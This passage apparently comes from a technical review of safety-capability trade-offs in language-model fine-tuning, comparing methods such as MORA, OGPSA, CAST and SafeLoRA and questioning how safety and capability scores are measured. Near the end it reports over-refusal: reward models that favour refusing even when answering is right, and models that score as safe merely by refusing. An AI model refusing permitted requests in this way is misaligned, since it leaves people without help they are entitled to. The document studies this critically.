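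Huang and colleagues attribute the conflict to training requests that involve only one objective. For harmful requests, over 30 per cent of the model's answers received the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 answers per request instead of 16 didn't improve the scores. This is only weak evidence that the requests limit the scores, because sampling more answers from the same model doesn't change how often each kind of answer occurs.

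Their method, MORA, uses a language model to merge such a request with one of the opposite kind. It then samples answers to the merged request and pairs the most helpful safe answer with the least helpful unsafe one. The preferred answer is usually better on both objectives, so the labels rarely contradict each other. When 5,856 of these examples replaced the pure safety data, the model scored 97 per cent for harmlessness and 79 per cent for helpfulness, both well above the scores with the plain mix.

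This was an improvement on these tests, but it is weak evidence about requests on which the objectives conflict. A model could do well on both tests by refusing the plainly harmful requests in one and answering the ordinary requests in the other, so the plain mix's 56 per cent for harmlessness was a failure of training, not a necessary result of being helpful. Another method in the same comparison, MO-ODPO, reached 95 per cent for harmlessness and 69 per cent for helpfulness without merging any requests.

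Sun and colleagues intervene in the gradients instead. Their method, OGPSA, computes gradients on small sets of general data and removes from the safety gradient g every part that points along them. The training step uses

g − UUᵀg

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the general gradients. To a first approximation, the step leaves the loss on the general data unchanged.

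On the two-target regression, this method would stop almost at once. At the performance target the general gradient is zero, so the first step goes straight towards the safety target. After that, the two gradients lie on the same line, and nothing remains of the safety gradient once the general direction is gone. If the method keeps working in a language model, much of the safety gradient must point in directions that the general data leave free. That part of the conflict is avoidable. (OGPSA updates the general gradients only every few steps, so some conflicting changes also get through.)

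With DPO on Qwen, the method did better than ordinary safety training on all four safety tests and on four of the six other tests. It lost less than a point on the remaining two, so the overall result comes close to shifting the frontier. On Llama, it raised the instruction-following score from 41 to 64 but lowered the StrongReject score from 98 to 86. That is a different compromise, though probably one that many developers would prefer.

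Sun and colleagues summarise the ten tests by averaging each score's percentage change from the starting model. This average is misleading when a starting score is close to zero. For Llama, after fine-tuning followed by DPO, the average gain is 33.0 per cent with OGPSA and 19.7 per cent without it. The whole difference comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the model scored 3.28 per cent with OGPSA and 0.28 per cent without it. Excluding SimpleQA, the average gain would be 28.6 per cent with OGPSA and 31.4 per cent without it. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests.

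A third approach trains only part of the network. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) score each attention head, one of the many small units a language model uses to relate words to each other. A head scores high if its safety and capability gradients point in opposite directions and switching it off harms capability more than it affects refusals. Their method, CAST, then trains only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores. Each cell of the table gives the average capability score, then the average safety score.

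| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 and 67.2 | 76.9 and 57.3 | 35.5 and 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 and 90.6 | 49.9 and 88.7 | 26.1 and 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 and 94.4 | 70.5 and 78.6 | 30.9 and 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 and 91.8 | 54.8 and 77.3 | 19.3 and 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 and 92.6 | 73.3 and 81.5 | 32.5 and 65.1 |

Training only the lowest-conflict heads dominates training every head only for Llama, although Cai and colleagues conclude that it dominates the frontier for all three models. For Qwen and Mistral, it preserves capability but loses 7 or 8 points of safety. It is better than training a random quarter of the heads on both measures only for Qwen. For Llama, the random quarter recovers 21 of the 25 points of capability, so most of the benefit comes from changing less of the model.

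The scores do carry some information, however. For all three models, the lowest-conflict heads preserved more capability than the highest-conflict heads, by 5 to 18 points. In the regression with an overlap of 0.01, suppose a developer starts at the performance target and sets only the second coefficient to its safety value. The safety loss falls from 1.01 to 0.01, and the performance loss rises by 0.01. If conflict in a language model is concentrated in the same way, it is worth finding the parts that can change with little loss of performance.

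Whether a method helps can also depend on the model and the task. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested SafeLoRA in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. SafeLoRA adjusts a fine-tuned model so that the changes made by fine-tuning stay close to the direction in which earlier safety training moved the weights. The table compares the most accurate SafeLoRA version with the most accurate version from ordinary fine-tuning. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers, both in per cent.

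| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B, school mathematics | 76.8 and 7.0 | 81.6 and 5.9 |
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 68.5 and 6.9 | 67.8 and 3.2 |
| Qwen-8B, science questions | 77.7 and 5.7 | 75.9 and 9.7 |

SafeLoRA improved both safety and accuracy in the first case, improved safety but slightly reduced accuracy in the second, and made both worse in the third. A single success is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another model or task.

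Xin and colleagues tested special optimisers against a whole frontier of ordinary mixes and found no gain. The studies of MORA, OGPSA and CAST also lack this comparison. Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with only one mix of safety and general data, and Huang and colleagues compared MORA with only one plain mix. Another mix might have done as well as OGPSA or MORA, particularly since the even mix in Sun's experiment had so little effect on safety.

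### Do conflicting labels slow the gains from data?

None of these experiments tests the central model's prediction that, with limited data, contradictory labels lower the scaling exponent. Huang and colleagues increased the number of merged requests from 0 to 5,000 while keeping 10,000 ordinary safety examples, which changed the mix of data as well as its amount. Helpfulness rose to as much as 73 per cent, and harmlessness stayed above 97 per cent once they had added merged requests. Wu and colleagues did measure how the loss fell with more data, but their datasets contained different kinds of text rather than conflicting answers to the same requests.

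A developer could test this directly by training copies of one model on datasets of several sizes, each with the same share of safety labels, and comparing them with copies trained only on performance labels. At ν = 0.34, a hundredfold increase in data should cut the performance loss to 21 per cent of its original value with performance labels alone, but only to 31 per cent with mixed labels, in the range where the slowdown applies. The developer would have to tune the regularisation penalty at each size, because in the regression the loss stops falling if the penalty is too small.

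The test would also need a third group of models, trained with random errors in place of the safety labels, because random labelling errors also lower the exponent. If only the mixed group's loss levelled off, that would suggest that the bias of the safety labels was the cause.

### What do the scores measure?

A model can score well on safety just by refusing. The harmless reward models preferred the refusal in 99 per cent of the cases where refusing was right, but preferred the answer in only 6 per cent of the cases where answering was right. They would score almost perfectly on a test that contained only the first kind of case. Tests of the trade-off should therefore include requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

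Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined the opposite problem, that a model can look unsafe because it has stopped making sense. They fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. For one Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions, the share of answers judged harmful rose from 27 to 49 per cent. But the fine-tuned model often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, as if they were exam questions, and Llama Guard, the model that judged the answers, classified many of these letters as unsafe. A judge that looked only for harmful information would presumably have called them safe, so incoherence can push a safety score in either direction. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the coherence of answers alongside their safety score.

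The result also depended on the test and the judge. After training on school mathematics, a Llama model was safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. The rate of compliance, measured by a judge that checked only for refusals, was higher than the rate of harmful answers, measured by Llama Guard, because some replies were safe without being refusals. For the smallest model, the two measures moved in opposite directions during training.

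Capability scores have similar problems. When Cai and colleagues trained all heads of the Llama model, its score on school mathematics fell from 87 to 21 per cent. Their examples of failures include one wrong answer and one right answer, both given without the steps the model used to write out. At least part of the measured alignment tax may therefore come from losing the habit of writing out steps, which a few worked examples in the training data might restore.
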